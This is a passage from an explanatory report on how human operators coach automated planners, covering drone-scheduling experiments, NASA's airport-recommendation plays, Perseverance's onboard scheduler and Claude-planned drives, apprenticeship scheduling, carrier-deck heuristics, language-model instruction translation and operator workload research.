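The single-goal group changed its settings an average of 28.3 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12.4 times for the group with tick boxes. This fits the example of plan C. When the orders put tracking first, fuel second and attacks third, an operator who could choose only one goal had to keep switching to get close to the right mixture. The tick boxes let an operator select all three goals, but not rank them.

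Three operators attacked a target while their orders forbade it, and all three were in the single-goal group. Clare and colleagues suspect that so much switching created more chances for error, but also mention inexperience, poor training and poor design. The operators had to approve each launch, so the goal setting cannot be the whole explanation. With only three such operators, all would come from the same group about 9% of the time even if the interface made no difference.

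Participants with tick boxes rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules than the others were. Four of the ten people in the single-goal group complained in writing about having only one choice.

Letting operators rank their criteria could give them more control without asking them for numbers. In an earlier study that Clare and colleagues describe, operators chose and ranked their criteria, and software converted the ranking into weights. They performed about as well as with a more manual method and took far fewer steps, although they were not under much time pressure.

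### Plays

Clare and colleagues report that Hanson's research group found that people who plan drone routes tend to think about overall goals and tactics instead of numbers. The group wanted a way to communicate such goals to the automated planner. Miller and his colleagues built a system for this called Playbook, which borrows the idea of a play from team sports. A captain who calls a play tells everyone what to do with one name, because the team has worked out the details beforehand.

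Miller's group identified tasks that partly autonomous aircraft commonly perform and grouped them into templates called plays. The operator picks a play, and the automation works out how to carry it out. This worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues think it may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, since the operator can only choose from plays written in advance. Like a fixed formula, a play can therefore fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Calling a play is still much quicker than adjusting five separate settings.

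NASA combined plays with adjustable weights in a program that recommends where an airliner should land if it cannot reach its destination. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a simulated ground station from which one person watches up to 30 aircraft. The planner scores each possible airport on factors such as weather, fuel, distance, terrain and the risk of each phase of flight, then adds up the scores and ranks the airports.

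The planner grew out of an earlier program that helped pilots land damaged aircraft. In those emergencies, time and safety mattered far more than anything else. Once NASA extended the program to handle bad weather, sick passengers and minor faults, the right priorities depended on the reason for landing.

The operator chooses from 13 plays, each with its own preset weights. A play also brings up a checklist that shows the operator's jobs in white and the automation's in blue. In one example, the operator calls the medical emergency play, which gives extra weight to arrival time and to the distance between airport and hospital. The planner recommends Cheyenne, where a trauma centre is 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the airport. An operator who thinks arrival time matters more can raise its weight and run the planner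 again.

Brandt and colleagues call this negotiating with the system, although the planner only recalculates. The right weights are not always a matter of opinion. If all that matters is how soon the passenger reaches a hospital, a minute in the air and a minute in an ambulance should count equally, because any other weighting would sometimes lead the planner to recommend the wrong airport.

Four dispatchers and two airline pilots tried the station with and without the new features. All six preferred the version with the features, and their average confidence that they had chosen a suitable airport was 7.83 out of 9, compared with 6.33 without. They rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness. But the preferred version also had the electronic checklist and a table explaining each recommendation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustable weights. Only six people took part, and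 their confidence doesn't show that the airports they chose were suitable.

Brandt, Russell and colleagues report in slides on the same study that participants did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve. The plays also needed branches, so that the procedure could change with the situation, and a more flexible division of work between the operator and the automation. Pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading, so the designers replaced them with descriptions in plain English. An operator who does not know what a weather score of 0.7 means can hardly judge how much weight to give it.

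### Constraints and strategies

Weights make some plans more attractive than others, while constraints rule plans out. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* makes a similar distinction between goals, which a plan must satisfy, and preferences, which it may or may not satisfy. For example, a traveler who must reach the airport by six and would rather not take the bus should still take it if nothing else will get them there in time. If the planner treats avoiding the bus as part of the goal, it will report that there is no way to get there.

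An operator can get some plans only by setting a constraint. Suppose the surveillance planner can choose plan A or B from before, or plan D, which covers 44% of the area and tracks 74% of the targets. D is a reasonable compromise, but no pair of weights will make the planner choose it. The planner chooses B when the coverage weight is less than 5/3 of the tracking weight, and A when it is more. At exactly 5/3, A and B tie and D scores slightly lower. If the operator instead requires the vehicles to track at least 70% of the targets and asks for the best coverage, the planner rejects A and chooses D over B.

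Too many constraints can leave no plan that satisfies them all. The planner may then report failure or offer the plan that violates the constraints least. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite network that took the second approach. The user picked the best of several imperfect schedules, corrected its mistakes and made room for emergency requests.

A strategy restricts how the planner builds a plan. An operator might tell the drone planner to serve the most distant clinics first, which leaves it with far fewer plans to compare. This helps if the operator is right, but if the best plan starts with a nearby clinic, the planner will never find it.

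The planner can also start the exchange. *Preference-Guided Planning* describes a planner that asks an expert for preferences only when it needs them, so the expert can give useful advice without understanding the whole planning process. The method assumes that the person is an expert, and the planner does not check the answers. A robotaxi that asks remote staff a question has much the same weakness.

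The operators of NASA's Perseverance rover coach its planner mostly by setting constraints. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that for more than two years, a team on Earth fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. On 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner took over the scheduling. The team now specifies a time window for each activity and limits on resources such as energy, and the rover decides when to start.

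Fixed timetables wasted time because the team had to plan for slow activities. On Curiosity, an earlier rover, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. An activity with a 60-minute slot would therefore finish after about 43 minutes, and a rover with a fixed timetable would wait for the other 17. On Board Planner can start the next activity early if its window is open and there is enough energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities. Radio signals take too long for anyone to correct a plan as it runs, so the team has to coach the planner in advance.

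### Learning from examples

Experts often cannot write down the rules they follow. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, 2015) describes the resource nurse on a maternity ward, who assigns patients to nurses and rooms, delays some procedures for more urgent ones, and decides when to turn new patients away. Gombolay calculates that with about ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients, there could be more than 10<sup>63</sup> combinations to consider at a single moment. The nurse relies on rules of thumb learned over years of work.

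Gombolay's approach, which he calls apprenticeship scheduling, lets software learn the rules from examples of an expert's choices. In a simple version, the program compares each task the expert chose with the tasks the expert passed over at that moment. If the expert usually picks the task with the nearest deadline, except when a room is about to become free, the program can learn both the habit and the exception without anyone stating them.

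*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), a later paper with the same title, reports that a program trained on 15 demonstrations chose the correct next action up to 95% of the time. That is impressive for so little data, but errors accumulate over a schedule. If errors were independent, a program with 95% accuracy would match the expert on every one of 20 choices only about 36% of the time. The other 64% of schedules would not necessarily be bad, because a choice that differs from the expert's may be no worse.

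In another test, nurses and physicians agreed with such a program's advice 90% of the time, according to Gombolay (2017). Their agreement shows that people who know the work found the advice sensible, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

A planner that copies an expert also copies the expert's mistakes. The 2018 paper therefore combines the learned rules with an optimiser, which searches for a better schedule. A good starting schedule makes that search faster, because the optimiser can discard whole groups of schedules that cannot beat it.

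Experts also disagree. One dispatcher may clear the short jobs first to free up staff, while another starts the longest job first so that it finishes on time. A program that averages the two may start with medium-length jobs, which neither dispatcher would do. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that deals with this by inferring each expert's style along with the rules all the experts share. The program matched the experts' choices almost perfectly on artificial problems and 88.22% of the time on a planning problem with real-world data.

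Learning from examples is a borderline case of coaching. It fits the definition if the operator on duty supplies the examples and the planner still works out the schedule, but it is closer to retraining if engineers collect the examples months earlier and install the result. People have a great deal of influence over the planner in both cases, but in the second the operator on duty has very little.

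### Coaching in words

Until recently, an operator could coach a planner only through controls its designers had provided. Language models now let people state goals and constraints in ordinary sentences, which software converts into a form a planner can use.

In *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026), the operator coaches the planner by describing the kind of ground a rover can cross. A model trained on images and text scores every pixel of a camera image by how well it fits the description. The software projects the scores onto the ground, adapts them to the rover and treats the result as a map of speeds. An ordinary planner then finds the quickest route. The researchers tested the system on a real rover, indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers across 200 artificial terrains.

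The operator's wording matters because it affects the speeds the planner uses. Suppose a rover can cross 20 metres of sand or take a 50-metre detour over rock. If the operator writes "flat, solid rock", the software might allow 0.1 metres a second on rock and 0.02 on sand. The sand would take 1,000 seconds and the detour 500, so the planner would choose the detour. If the operator writes "smooth ground", the sand might score as well as the rock. Crossing it would then seem to take only 200 seconds, and the rover would drive into the sand. The planner works correctly in both cases, since it finds the quickest route on the map it has.

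A language model can also act as an interface between a team and an existing planner. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes an assistant for scientists who plan a lunar rover's work at each site, where the rover has to avoid steep slopes and places without radio contact. Scientists who do not know how the planner works can ask "what if" questions by requesting a new route under different conditions, and the assistant explains the result in their own vocabulary.

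### The rover drives of December 2025

*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) describes the first drives on another planet planned by generative AI, which Perseverance made on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human drivers normally study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, the laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models, which identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

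Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover before it planned anything. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers ran the plan through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables.

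The drivers also made some minor changes. They divided the route more precisely where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Claude had not seen the images from the ground, which showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. Sand is a serious danger to a rover. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

The drivers coached Claude by supplying their accumulated experience, which it used even for the first draft. JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which is true of that draft at most, because the drivers then edited the plan by moving waypoints themselves. The drivers could instead have coached Claude again by giving it the ground images and asking for a new route. Editing was probably quicker for one narrow corridor, but if the same problem kept appearing,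 providing ground images every time would make more sense.

The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve their route-planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm this, and the saving depends on how long it takes to check a plan. Under JPL's method, the drivers could at least see the whole route and change it before the drive began, which is a good time to make edits.

### What can go wrong between words and constraints

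Suppose the operator in the concert example types "keep the drones away from the concert". The planner cannot use this sentence, so a language model has to turn it into a rule. Several rules would be reasonable translations:

| Rule the software enters | What happens |
|---|---|
| No drone may cross the park today | The planner protects the crowd and still serves every clinic |
| Each minute over the park adds 5 to a route's score | Drones that would cross only briefly still do so |
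| No drone may come within a kilometre of the park today | A clinic beside the park gets no medicine |
| No drone may cross the park | Drones are still making detours next week |

The second rule turns a constraint into a weight. In the original example, the direct route scored 55 and the route across the park scored 50. If the crossing takes half a minute, the new rule raises the park route's score only to 52.5, so the drone still flies over the crowd. The third rule includes a guessed distance that the operator never gave, and the fourth leaves out when the rule should end. All four rules produce plans that look normal on a screen.

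Some requests have no correct translation into terms the planner can use. If an operator asks for quiet routes near a school and the planner has no data on noise, the language model might substitute distance from the school or leave the request out. With tick boxes, the operator would have seen at once that noise was not among the options. A text box accepts any request, so the operator can't see the planner's limits unless the software reports which parts of a request it could not use.

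Instructions also pile up, and after a busy morning the planner may be following a dozen typed rules, including some that conflict or that the operator has forgotten. The screen should list the active rules, show closed areas on the map and make each rule easy to delete. It would also help if the planner treated each new instruction as a "what if" query first, showing the operator which routes would change before they accept it. In the concert example, the operator would then see immediately that the clinic would lose its delivery.

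A plain-language explanation is a weaker check if it comes from the same model that translated the request, because the model may repeat its misreading fluently. Simulation can miss a mistake about the goal. JPL's tests could predict hazards along a route and check that the rover would accept the commands, but they would not catch a safe, valid route to the wrong rock.

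## When coaching improves a plan and when it does harm

A planner can follow an instruction correctly and still produce a worse plan. If an operator closes the wrong park to drones, or closes the right one after the concert there has ended, the drones fly longer routes and nobody is safer. Coaching a brittle planner therefore helps only if the operator can improve on its plan.

### The argument for coaching

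The argument has five premises:

1. The planner scores only what its designers have put into numbers.
2. Something else matters.
3. The operator notices it in time.
4. The interface lets the operator tell the planner about it.
5. The improvement is worth more than the time, effort and mistakes that coaching adds.

All five hold in the concert example. The map shows housing but not crowds, the crowd matters, the operator has heard about the concert, the software has a control for closing an area, and a few detours do little harm. But the argument fails if any one of them does not hold. An operator who learns of the concert only when a drone is already above the crowd is too late, and one who can only re-rank the clinics cannot pass the information on.

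The first premise is the safest to assume. Clare and colleagues, who tested adjustable goals in OPS-USERS, note that a planner's formula typically contains only the variables its designers identified, with fixed weights. A language model that plans has no such list, but it can still use only what it has learned or been given. Claude, for example, planned the Perseverance drives without the ground-level images.

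Whether the other premises hold depends on the mission, the operator and the interface. Few experiments test them separately, so it is often unclear which premise led to a good or bad result.

### The obedient operator

Cummings and colleagues measured what people add to OPS-USERS by comparing them with someone who accepted every schedule the planner proposed. After about half an hour of training, 31 participants each supervised three 10-minute missions. A green button and a sound signaled when the planner had a better schedule. These prompts came about every 30 seconds in one mission, 45 in another and 120 in the third. The planner could produce a new schedule roughly every 10 seconds, but the researchers held back the extra ones to keep the intervals steady.

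For the comparison, one person ran 27 missions, nine at each interval. This obedient operator opened the schedule tool at every prompt, generally responded within half a second, accepted every proposal and never added a search task.

The researchers compared these missions with those of nine participants they called collaborators. The collaborators generally looked at a new schedule when the software prompted them, but changed about 30% of the schedules before approving them.

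| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time for which the vehicles kept track of targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators had little room to improve the planner's tracking, since it already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. They also had little room to improve attacks, because the armed aircraft followed simple rules once an operator had labelled a target hostile.

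The gap in area searched closed at 120 seconds because the planner did better. The vehicles search when they have no other tasks. When new schedules arrive less often, new tracking and attack tasks wait longer for release, which leaves the vehicles more time to search. The collaborators searched about as much area at 120 seconds as at 45. However, the evidence that the gap changed with the interval is weaker than it looks. The difference was clear at the two shorter intervals and not significant at 120 seconds, but a direct test of whether the gap depended on the interval found no effect (p = 0.501).

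At 120 seconds, the collaborators still found more targets although they covered no more ground. This is the experiment's best evidence that operators contributed judgement and did not simply make the vehicles search more. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were better at judging where to search, when to revisit an area and when to abandon a poor plan.

The number of targets found rose by up to half, but the number of hostile targets destroyed stayed the same. Cummings and colleagues describe destroying targets as the final goal and use the number found to indicate how good the search was. The benefit for this mission is therefore less certain than it would be for a rescue service, where finding more people is valuable in itself.

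### What the 50% leaves out

The nine collaborators were also the best performers among the 31 participants, and Cummings and colleagues left out the other 22 partly for that reason. The 50% therefore shows what good operators can add, but it is weak evidence of what a typical operator would add.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the planner finds 10 targets with an obedient operator, the nine collaborators find 15 each, and the other 22 participants find 9 each. The collaborators' gain is 50%, but the average for all 31 is about 10.7 targets, a gain of only 7%. An organisation might get the larger gain if it could select or train operators to work like the best nine, but it might get the smaller gain, or none, if it used its existing staff without further training.

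The obedient operator was a single person, but accepting every schedule takes no judgement, so those 27 missions mostly measured the planner. A bigger problem is that this person, unlike the collaborators, never changed a schedule and never added a search task. Either difference could explain the gain. The collaborators presumably also took longer to approve each schedule, which may have delayed other tasks and left the vehicles more time to search, much as a longer interval did.

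An operator who accepted every schedule but added search tasks would have helped distinguish between these explanations. If that operator had found just as many extra targets, designers could have simplified or removed the schedule-editing tool.

It is also unclear from the experiment whether people supplied information the planner lacked or made up for its limited search. The vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead, so an operator who sent one across the map could have been compensating for that limit. Software that planned further ahead might have found the same targets without help. The experiment ran on a Pentium 4 computer, and a modern one could probably search much further in the same time. A longer search would not supply information missing from the formula, such as a local officer's knowledge of where smugglers hide their boats.

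### Operators who ignored the prompts

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) analyze the other participants in a companion paper, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Operators who ignored the software's prompts to consider a new plan, and replanned rapidly when they chose to, increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Rapid replanning in general could also cause high workload and poorer performance.

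Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that about 35% of participants in the earlier experiment found the planner frustrating, and that operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between replans. An operator who has just found a target wants the vehicles to deal with it immediately, and two minutes is a fifth of a 10-minute mission.

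The best performers changed nearly a third of the schedules, so these results do not show that operators should simply obey the planner. Unlike the others, they considered its proposal when it arrived, before deciding whether to change it. Participants also chose how to work, so the results do not prove that ignoring prompts caused the poor performance. The collaborators played more video games than average, and people who are good at such games might both follow prompts and search well. A participant whose mission was going badly might also have started replanning out of desperation.

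Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. Participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and none of the nine collaborators had served. Because the system is designed for military use, the people most likely to operate it may be the least inclined to work with it in the way that succeeded.

Frequent replanning can also help with one goal while hurting another. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports a later experiment that let operators set how often they were prompted to replan. More replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much each goal matters.

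### Veterans' rules on the carrier deck

The flight deck of an aircraft carrier shows more clearly what a planner's formula can leave out. When equipment fails, supervisors there have to reschedule launches and landings quickly, and they do it without software, using rules learned from experience. *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, by Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, lists nine of these rules, based on interviews and meetings with more than two dozen experienced naval personnel. They include changing the schedule as little as possible, spreading work evenly across the deck and landing an aircraft with a fuel leak first.

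The researchers compared the rules with an integer linear program, which represents each choice as a whole number, in this case 1 if an aircraft starts a certain task at a certain moment and 0 if it does not. The program looked for the schedule with the lowest sum of task completion times, each weighted by the aircraft's priority. It stopped after about half a second, with a schedule within about 2% of the best possible by this measure.

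One operator replanned three simulated emergencies, 30 times by hand with the veterans' rules and 30 times with the program. The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the program on three, with no significant difference on the other three. But most differences were small. Total mission times differed by about a minute at most, in missions that lasted about 45 minutes or more.

In the first emergency, a launch catapult failed. Both methods divided the aircraft evenly between the two catapults that still worked, and the missions took equally long. But the program's schedules kept the crew busy slightly longer, by about one minute per person, because the program used average crew arrival times and had no data on where the crew actually were.

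In the second emergency, 20 aircraft were coming in to land when one developed a fuel leak and another a hydraulic fault. The veterans' rules moved the leaking aircraft 11 places forward in the landing order. The program had to land it before its fuel reached a critical level, and moving it one place was enough. Missions finished in 54.4 minutes on average under the program, compared with 55.5 under the rules.

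The third emergency combined a fuel leak with two urgent launches. The program again moved the leaking aircraft forward by only one place, but changed the positions of almost all the others. Each change caused a small delay that the formula did not include, and together the delays cancelled the benefit. Missions took 47.2 minutes, compared with 45.9 under the rules, which changed the order far less.

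These cases strongly support the premise that factors outside the formula matter. They do not measure the value of coaching, because a person also set the program's goals and the researchers did not test the program without a person. The simulation was the researchers' own model of a flight deck, which naval staff reviewed but nobody could check against detailed records.

It is also unclear whether the veterans or the program handled the leaking aircraft better. A safety margin helps only when something else goes wrong, and the program's smaller margins did no serious harm in these simulations. Ryan and colleagues suggest that deck schedules may have more slack than the veterans assume. They may be right, but 30 runs of each emergency are too few to rule out a rare accident that would outweigh many saved minutes.

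### When the interface cannot carry the message

With an earlier version of the carrier software, a person could know what was wrong and still be unable to help. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes the controls. The operator drags each of four groups (aircraft in flight, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) to one of five levels of importance. The operator can also mark individual aircraft as priorities and suggest earlier or later times for their tasks. The planner then proposes a schedule for approval.

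In the early tests, a catapult shut down whenever a crew member stepped inside its warning boundary. The person would normally move away within moments, but the planner treated the catapult as permanently out of action and sent every aircraft elsewhere. In the launch emergency, missions replanned with the software took longer than those replanned by hand and did worse on a measure of how well vehicles avoided each other.

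Anyone watching the deck could see that the crew member would soon move and free the catapult, but none of the controls that Ryan and colleagues describe would let an operator tell the planner this. Raising the priority of the waiting aircraft would not have brought the catapult back into the plan. The operator could have waited for the crew member to move and then asked for another schedule, losing some time, or planned the launches by hand.

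For a problem this predictable, the best solution is probably to change the planner. A designer can add a rule that a blocked catapult becomes available again after a short time, so that no operator has to notice the problem. Ryan and colleagues similarly suggest adding the veterans' rules to the program as constraints or alternative goals. During an emergency, operators would then not have to enter rules that everyone on the deck already follows. Coaching is more useful for events that are too varied or too rare to build into the planner.

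### Better routes from imperfect human plans

People can also improve a plan when the formula leaves nothing out. Clare, Maere and Cummings cite several experiments in which human guidance improved a computer's search for vehicle routes. Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues tested a simple form of such guidance with underwater vehicles in *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*. Sixteen people drew routes on a map so that vehicles with different sensors could visit all the right places in the shortest time. They had to create a new plan for three problems and improve an existing one for three others. The problems ranged from 10 tasks for two vehicles to 32 tasks for four.

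The software used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of plans and keeps the better ones. It started either from its own initial plans or from those the participants had drawn. On five of the six problems, the participants' plans were significantly worse than the software's. But on the large planning problem and the medium and large replanning problems, the software did significantly better when it started from human plans. The biggest improvement was on the medium replanning problem, where the median cost fell from about 54,000 to 49,000, or 9%. On the two small problems, starting from human plans made no difference.

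This is probably because the software got stuck on plans that no small change would improve, although very different plans would have been better. When the software replanned alone, its results were nearly all the same. The participants' plans were more varied and gave it other places to start. Some of the best results on the medium planning problem came when the software repaired human plans that broke the rules, for instance by leaving out a task.

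This separate argument for human help does not assume that the formula is missing something. But more computing can replace the help, and Ameri and colleagues think it would probably remove most of the difference. The comparison already favoured the human plans somewhat. Participants had 4 to 10 minutes for each problem, which was more than the software used. They could also see how far each attempt was from the best solution the software had found in two hours, information an operator with a new problem would not have.

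### Strategy before the mission, details during it

In disaster response, the planning problem can be too large for software to solve without human guidance. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination*, by Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez, describes three field exercises in a park. Each team, with eight people in the field and two commanders, had 90 minutes to rescue casualties and restore gas, water and power. There were 15 sites, and teams had to survey a site to learn who was injured or what was broken there. The researchers tried several automated planners on a much simpler version, with no surprises and every casualty known in advance, and only two could handle even five sites.

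In the STaC system, people set the strategy. They divided the team into groups and gave each group a sequence of places and kinds of work, with limits such as rescuing no more than six people before moving on. The software then assigned individuals as reports came in. If a survey showed that a repair needed only one of two people, the software sent the other ahead to the next job.

The STaC team beat a team that used only radios by 26%, 26% and 24%. The radio team was a serious competitor, with a week of training and coaching from a retired Marine commander. But its commanders could take minutes to gather reports and decide what to do, and they sometimes sent people to sites where nobody needed them. A third team used different software and scored below the radio team, so software support did not guarantee an improvement.

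Only one team used each method in each exercise, so the percentages partly reflect differences between teams. Computer simulations help separate the effect of the strategy from that of the software. When Maheswaran and colleagues replaced the STaC team's strategies with simpler ones and kept the same software, the scores fell, so the quality of the human guidance mattered. But in two of the three exercises, some simple strategies matched or beat the radio team, which suggests that quick and reliable assignment was also a large part of the advantage.

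The teams received the scenarios 24 hours in advance and wrote their strategies before the exercise began. This avoided much of the effort of coaching, because nobody had to work out a new strategy while reports were arriving. It also means that the exercises provide little evidence of whether a commander would notice a flawed strategy in time. The version the researchers tested had no way to change the strategy during the mission, although they planned to add one.

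### Editing an AI agent's plan

The evidence is less encouraging when people have to find faults in a plan that looks finished. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it acted, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

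Three of the agent's plans initially scored the maximum 5 out of 5, and editing made all three worse on average. The decline was largest for the alarm task. Among people who could not correct the agent as it acted, the success rate was 95% with the original plan and 75% when they could edit it. Some decline was almost inevitable because edits could not raise a perfect score. But editing also lowered the average score of a flawed plan for booking a television repair.

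Editing the plan clearly helped with one task, in which the user wanted to make two currency transactions. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. Participants had learned how to split a step, and when they could edit the plan, the success rate rose from zero, but only to between 10% and 13%.

Most participants did not notice anything wrong with the three flawed plans. For each plan, no more than 27% of any group judged correctly whether to trust it. The plans were clear and well organised, and some participants said they could see nothing to improve. Being able to edit the plans did not make participants' judgements more accurate, and it made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

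In the 1990s, Smith, McCoy and Layton described a related danger in their studies of people using flight-planning software. In conditions its designers had not foreseen, the software could lead users into poor plans. This weakens the premise that the operator will notice what the planner has missed, because the planner's proposal can influence what the operator looks for. An operator who considers the weather before seeing the recommended route may be better able to question it.

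Correcting the agent as it acted helped more consistently than editing the plan, although the benefit was significant for only one task. The agent had a good plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Success rose from about 6% to 23% when people could intervene. They could compare a specific itinerary with the request, which is easier than predicting how software will carry out a written step. Users of Claude Code, who reject plans far more often than single actions, may find that correcting the plan helps more consistently.

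The study provides only limited evidence about coaching. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so its success rates are out of date. More importantly, the participants had no information that the agent lacked, because both had read a task description that contained every requirement. A real traveller might know that her father cannot climb stairs, and could improve a plan that looked perfect to everyone else. The study tested whether people can proofread a plan, which is a different skill from supplying a missing goal. Participants also rewrote the steps by hand, which is closer to taking over the planning than to coaching.

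### What separates the tasks where people helped

People helped most clearly when they had something specific to contribute and the software could work out the consequences. In OPS-USERS, they chose areas to search and the vehicles found the paths. In the disaster exercises, they decided which kinds of work came first and the software assigned the people. People added little to target tracking and small routing problems, where the software had all the relevant numbers and enough time to calculate. Tracking several moving targets is hard for a person but suits a computer, so difficulty alone does not explain where people helped.

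The benefit also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose a fraction q of its plans have a fault the operator could correct. The operator corrects such a fault with probability d, which gains G points, and damages a sound plan with probability e, which loses L points. Each review costs C points in time and attention. The average gain per plan is

qdG − (1 − q)eL − C

Suppose the operator corrects half of the faulty plans for a gain of 10 points each, damages a tenth of the sound plans for a loss of 5 points each, and loses 0.2 points on every review. If 20% of plans are faulty, the average gain per plan is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. If a better planner reduces the share of faulty plans to 5%, the average becomes 0.25 − 0.475 − 0.2, a loss of about 0.4 points. The operator is as skilled as before but now does more harm than good. With these numbers, reviewing plans is worthwhile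 only if more than about 13% are faulty.

Operators can still coach a good planner, but they should have a reason to intervene. For example, news of a concert makes a fault in today's plan much more likely, even if the planner is right on 95% of days. If half the plans that the operator reviews for such reasons are faulty, the average gain is just over 2 points per review. A gain of 10 points is also far too low if the fault could kill someone, and even a rare fault of that kind can justify checking every plan.

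Designers can also reduce the harm. The editing tool in the plan-then-execute study did not show how the agent would interpret a changed step, and participants could not return to the plan once the agent had started. He et al. suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step. A person who split a step would then see two transactions instead of one, and a person who had spoiled the alarm plan might notice before the alarm failed to ring.

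## Workload: too much and too little

Reviewing and changing plans takes up an operator's limited time and attention. Mental workload is the share of a person's capacity for perceiving, thinking and deciding that their work uses at a given moment. It depends on the person as well as the work, so a task that fully occupies a beginner may leave an expert free to do something else.

Workload depends on how hard the tasks are as well as how many there are. Confirming ten refuelling stops may be easier than deciding whether one blurred image shows a hostile boat. Workload also differs from utilisation, the share of a session that the operator spends on tasks. Two operators who are each busy half the time both have a utilisation of 50%, but one who is identifying targets is probably working much harder than one who is acknowledging routine messages.

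### How researchers measure it

Utilisation is the easiest measure to collect, because software can log when the operator does something. In one OPS-USERS experiment, Clare and colleagues counted operators as busy when they created search tasks, identified targets, approved attacks, exchanged chat messages or compared schedules. They did not count watching the map, although careful watching is also work.

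The omission can be large. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, had nine students supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The required tasks would have kept an operator busy for 2.1% of the time, but the students added tasks of their own and were busy for 14.6%:

required: 0.021 × 240 minutes ≈ 5 minutes

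actual: 0.146 × 240 minutes ≈ 35 minutes

Two researchers watched videos of the sessions and judged that the students gave the simulation their full attention 64% of the time, or about 154 minutes. Even if all 35 busy minutes fell within that time, the students paid full attention for about two more hours, which utilisation does not measure.

Reaction time on a second task is one way to measure an operator's spare capacity. An experimenter might ask the operator to press a key whenever a light comes on. If that takes one second when the operator has nothing else to do and four seconds during a mission, the mission is probably using most of the operator's capacity. But a slow response can also mean that the operator saw the light and finished something more important first. The second task also adds a little work, and it tests the operator only when the light comes on.

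Researchers can also ask people how hard the work felt, for example with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) used three of these scales to test an AI assistant that interpreted a drone mission for its operator. Seven people rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the assistant than without it. They knew when they had help, and each task lasted about five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about workload over a long shift. The questionnaire also relies on memory and reduces a whole task to a few ratings, so one very hard minute in an easy hour may hardly affect them.

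Body sensors can track workload as it changes, without interrupting the operator. They record signals such as heart rate, breathing and voice, and software estimates workload from the pattern. But heart rate also rises when a person is frightened or has just climbed the stairs.

### The 70% limit

Researchers often state that operators perform worse once their utilisation passes 70%. The figure comes largely from air traffic control, where David Schmidt used queueing theory in 1978 to analyse controllers' workload. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. People with 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three measures than those with 8 or 12, and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% was a valid threshold for predicting a significant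 drop in performance.

Their experiment shows that people can have too many missiles to supervise, but it is weaker evidence that performance drops at a particular percentage of utilisation. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it could only place the drop between 12 and 16 missiles. Larger fleets also gave people more to watch and remember, which could have harmed performance regardless of utilisation.

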